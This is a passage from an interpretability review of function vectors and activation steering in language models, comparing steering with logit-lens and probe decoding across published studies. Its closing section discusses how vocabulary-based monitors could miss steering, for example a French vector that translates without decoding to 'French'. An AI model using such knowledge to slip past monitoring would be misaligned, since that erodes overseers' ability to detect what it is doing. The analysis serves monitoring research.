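Most of the vectors decode to members of the answer's domain. The vector for capitals decodes to city names, and the vector for products and their makers decodes to Microsoft, Motorola, Samsung, Disney and IBM. The vector for currencies decodes to "Japanese", "Chinese" and "Arabic", from which a reader would probably guess the wrong domain. These words may appear because full names such as "Japanese yen" begin with a nationality. The vectors for translation into French, German and Spanish decode to fragments and symbols.

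Yet adding the French vector makes GPT-J write in French. The model normally explains that "daily" means "every day", but with the vector added it writes "tous les jours". On another prompt, it gives the French word for "link" and continues in French. The vector clearly contains something about French, although none of its top five tokens is a French word.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

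Todd and colleagues also tested whether the decoded words are enough to do a vector's work. They took the probabilities that the lens gives for a function vector, kept only the top $k$ tokens, and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

$$\hat{v}_{t,k} = \arg\min_{v}\ \text{CE}\big(Q_{t,k},\, D(v)\big)$$

Here $Q_{t,k}$ is the distribution to match, $D(v)$ is the lens reading of the new vector, and CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The match was nearly perfect for the top 100 tokens. These are the accuracies on bare prompts:

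| Task | Some of the top tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47% | 23% | 27% |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 71% | 6% | 52% |
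| English to French | fragments | 45% | 5% | 42% |

For antonyms, two vectors with almost identical top-100 lists differ in accuracy by a factor of ten. The five-token agreement between the lists from head 25 of layer 16 is therefore very weak evidence that the outputs do the same thing.

Capitals are the exception, since the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens keeps most of the original's accuracy, although the result varied a lot between runs. When the possible answers are a fairly small set of names, making all of those names more likely seems to account for much of the vector's effect.

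The results for the full vocabulary are harder to interpret. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so an exact match on every token should determine the vector almost completely, except for its mean and length, which LayerNorm removes. The lost accuracy must come from small mismatches or from a vector of the wrong length. Any repeat of the test should first scale the rebuilt vector to the original's length, since a vector with the right content could fail just because it is too short.

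A researcher could run the same test on lexical task heads by building a vector that decodes to the same 100 tokens as head 25's average output on capitals, patching it in at the same scale, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

### Effects that the direct reading misses

A function vector's effect on the output differs a lot from its decoding. Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to a prompt about South Africa and recorded which tokens gained the most log probability. The first token of "Pretoria" gained 4.7, and the first tokens of "Johannesburg", "Durban", "Cape Town" and "Kimberley" gained between 3.7 and 4.2. "London", which is near the top of the vector's decoding, gained only 1.3.

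The later layers must have combined the vector with the country in the prompt, because the vector is the same for every country. Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley are not national capitals, so on this prompt the vector's effect looks more like "a city in this country" than "the capital of this country". We can therefore also ask whether function vectors represent the task or only the type of answer, even though their causal effect is well established.

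Two further results count against explaining these vectors by their direct contributions. Function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last third or so of the model, whereas a direct push toward the right words should work there as well. And a fixed push can't produce antonyms at all. If adding $v$ turned the vector for "big" into the one for "small", and also turned "small" back into "big", then

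$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

The antonym vector is not zero and works in both directions, so later layers must do something more than add it to the word.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering and decoding on a larger scale, using 12 tasks and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed.

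These function vectors are not sums of head outputs. For each template, Nadaf averaged the whole residual stream $h$ at the last position over 15 prompts with five examples each, and subtracted the average for the same 15 inputs without examples:

$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{with examples}} - \overline{h}_{\text{without examples}}$$

Steering "succeeded" if adding a multiple of this vector gave more than 10% accuracy at the best layer and strength. Decoding "succeeded" if, at the best layer, the logit lens put the first token of the right answer in its top ten on more than 10% of prompts. With 12 tasks and six models, there are 72 cases. The right-hand column below recounts them from the appendix, using steering accuracy averaged over the eight templates:

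| Result | Published count | Count with average steering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Steering only | 10 | 9 |
| Decoding only | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Nadaf emphasizes the ten cases where only steering succeeded. In the most striking case, capitals in the base version of Llama, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the lens stayed at or below 5.6% at every layer. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation that later layers carry out, not directions toward the answer.

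The recount matters because the paper defines success by the average over templates, while the published table matches the best template's accuracy. For capitals, the best template reaches 88%, but the average is 66.5%. Naming a word's category in base Llama counts as steerable at 40%, but its average is 8.5%, below the threshold. With averages, the two kinds of mismatch are almost equally common.

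The eight cases of "decoding only" are no more reliable. Three involve rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment, for which Nadaf replaced the usual lens test with a positive-or-negative classification on which guessing would easily score above 10%. Four involve spelling a word backwards, where the first token may be just a letter or two. Nadaf also says that steering is at least as accurate as decoding for every task and model, but the paper's appendix has counterexamples. For English to Spanish in base Mistral, the lens reaches 100% accuracy and the best steering result is 92%.

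### How much of the gap comes from scoring

Nadaf counts steering as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the generated text, which for most tasks is up to five tokens long. The lens reading counts as correct only if it gives the answer's first token at the position where generation begins. A model that writes "the city of Tokyo" when the answer is "Tokyo" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test.

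The two scores also come from different runs. In the main comparison, the lens reads the model without steering, and at the last layer it gives the model's own output. The lens score for capitals in base Llama peaks at that layer, at 5.6%. Without steering, the model gives the right capital only 8% of the time, so the lens is roughly consistent with what the model does in those runs. The model evidently knows many of the capitals, since five examples raise its accuracy to 84%, but in the runs the lens reads, it mostly isn't about to name them, so they are rarely near the top of its predictions.

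Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. For capitals in base Llama, the reading never rose above 7.8% in any later layer or template, which is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy. The model always writes its most likely token, so if it had usually begun with the capital, the lens at the last layer would usually have ranked that token first. Either the capital usually came later in the text, or Nadaf checked the lens for a different token from the one the model wrote. Reading the stream just before the answer begins would show which.

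In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering did make the answer readable: logit-lens accuracy for the colors of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that steering rewrites the residual stream in Mistral but works in a less visible way, such as redirecting attention, in Llama and Gemma. The same pattern could arise if Mistral tends to start its response with the answer, so testing this suggestion requires controlling for where the answer begins.

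The paper's largest gap between steering and the lens is for naming a word's first letter, where steering in instruction-tuned Llama reaches 96% and the lens 4.7%. This gap is also among the least reliable. Steering counts as correct if the right letter appears anywhere in three tokens of text, so if the match ignores case, "the letter" would be correct for words beginning with T, H, E, L or R. The lens is scored on the letter without a leading space, but a model continuing a sentence would often write the letter with one, which is a separate token in Llama.

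The first-letter vector itself is more informative. In base Llama, about 82% of its top 50 tokens are single characters, but they don't identify the right letter for a particular word, because the same vector is used for every word. Like "Moscow, Bangkok, Paris", the list shows the kind of answer but not the answer itself. Nadaf's other vectors show almost none of this information. Averaged over tasks, only 0.3% to 3.5% of their top 50 tokens, depending on the model, are correct answers for any input, even though some of these vectors steer with over 90% accuracy.

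### Trying stronger decoders

One possible explanation for the blank readings is that the middle layers use different coordinates, so Nadaf repeated the test with a simplified tuned lens. It left 13 of 14 undecodable cases undecodable. (The main table has only ten such cases. The extra four are probably the sentiment task, scored here by its first token like the others.)

This is a weak check. The simplified lens can stretch and shift each coordinate separately but can't mix them, so it can't undo a rotation. Nadaf also trained it to reproduce the final stream of unsteered runs. In base Llama, the capital was rarely among the top ten predictions in those runs, so even a lens that reproduced that stream perfectly would rarely show it.

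Nadaf then trained a probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, to predict the answer from the unsteered stream. The test used only inputs that the probe had not seen in training. A sufficiently flexible probe can score well without finding anything about the particular input, so Nadaf trained an identical one on a control task in which each input had a randomly reassigned answer. A case counted as decodable only if the real probe reached 10% and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points:

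| Case | Real probe | Control | Decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 91% | 35% | Yes |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 49% | 31% | Yes |
| Category of a word, Llama base | 44% | 18% | Yes |
| Capital, Llama base | 40% | 13% | Yes |
| Capital, Mistral instruct | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| First letter, Llama base | 33% | 31% | No |
| Synonym, Mistral instruct | 5% | 4% | No |
| Color of an object, three models | 82% to 88% | 88% to 99% | No |

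The probe recovered five of the ten cases, so in those five the stream held some information about the answer even though the lens reading was blank. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, and calls them the strongest evidence that steering can work without decodable information.

The control is valuable because 88% on colors would have looked like a clear success without it. But the three color cases provide little evidence about whether the stream contains the object's color. There are only about eight colors, and the score counts an answer anywhere in the top ten, so a probe that always lists all the colors would score almost perfectly. Scoring only the probe's top token would be a better test.

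Another limitation affects tasks where nearly every input has its own answer. If "Tokyo" was never an answer in training, the probe cannot learn when to predict it. This would explain why the probe got none of the past-tense verbs or plurals in either Gemma model, although the plain logit lens found between 67% and 90% of them. A failure on synonyms is therefore expected too. The probe's success on capitals in base Llama may depend on capitals that share a first token, such as "San" or "Port". It did best at layer 2 of 32, which is very early for recalling a fact.

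### How the construction affects the reading

Researchers use "function vector" for different objects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes function vectors, which come from selected heads, from task vectors, which come from the residual stream, but then calls both "function vectors". The two kinds of vector can affect accuracy very differently. In GPT-J, adding the average residual stream from one layer raised accuracy on bare prompts from 5.5% to only 9.5%, while adding the sum of head outputs raised it to 57.5%.

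Nadaf's subtraction matters even more for someone looking for task labels. All the templates name the task, so "The capital of Japan is" is worded the same way with and without examples. Whatever the instruction alone adds to the stream is in both averages and cancels. Suppose the toy model's average stream is (1, 0.1, 0.5) with examples and (1, 0.1, 0) without them. Both decode to "city", but their difference is (0, 0, 0.5), which decodes to "company". The vector could still steer the model, for instance by making it answer at once with a bare name, but its decoding would point to the wrong domain. This may partly explain why Nadaf's vectors decode to fragments and most of Todd and colleagues' vectors do not.

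A sum of head outputs can also mislead because large contributions may oppose each other. Wang (2026) studied Pythia models in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, using prompts that label pairs of digits A or B by a hidden rule. Among the heads sensitive to the labels, some supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it unchanged.

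Someone who tested only the combined group would conclude that these heads do not affect the answer. A head's role can also depend on the task. One group suppressed the right answer on a digit rule but supported it when Wang gave the model antonyms. A researcher should therefore read and ablate the parts of a sum separately before concluding from a blank decoding that the sum contains no task information. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) sums head outputs for each prompt instead of averaging over many, which would also help show whether contributions cancel between prompts.

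Comparing the vectors directly is not enough either. In base Llama, Nadaf's vectors for capitals worked almost as well on other templates as on their own (63% accuracy against 66.5%). But the similarity between two vectors' directions barely predicted whether one would work in the other's template. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation. Even if a head's average outputs after instructions and after examples are similar, patching is necessary to show that they work alike.

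### What this means for a monitor

None of this contradicts the lexical-task-head study. Nadaf's lens test checks for "Tokyo", so a stream that decoded to "city" at every layer would fail it. The test is also applied to the whole stream, where a label written by one head may be too weak to reach the top ten. A researcher could connect the studies by searching Nadaf's activations for the task words that Yang and colleagues listed, both in the whole stream and in each head's output.

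Nadaf warns that vocabulary-based monitoring tools may miss steering entirely. The scoring problems weaken the evidence from the 72 cases, but the French vector supports the warning independently of those cases. If someone added that vector to a model's activations, a monitor that decoded it and searched for "French" would probably find nothing, even as the model began to translate.

Ordinary prompts may be easier to monitor. The heads behind function vectors are mostly not the lexical task heads, so when a user asks for a translation, some heads may write "French" while others carry task information that doesn't decode. A monitor could then identify the task from the readable heads. It's unclear how often this would work, because a head counts as a lexical task head if it writes a listed word on at least 10% of prompts.

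If the tasks are known in advance, developers can train a classifier on the heads' full output vectors, which doesn't depend on readable words. They would have to train it on some prompt styles and test it on others, with a control task like Nadaf's to check that it hasn't merely learned which answers are common. It can recognize only the tasks in its training set, whereas decoding the heads into words sometimes reveals a task that nobody thought to include. A monitor could reasonably use both, and investigate when a task word appears without assuming that the task is absent when none does.
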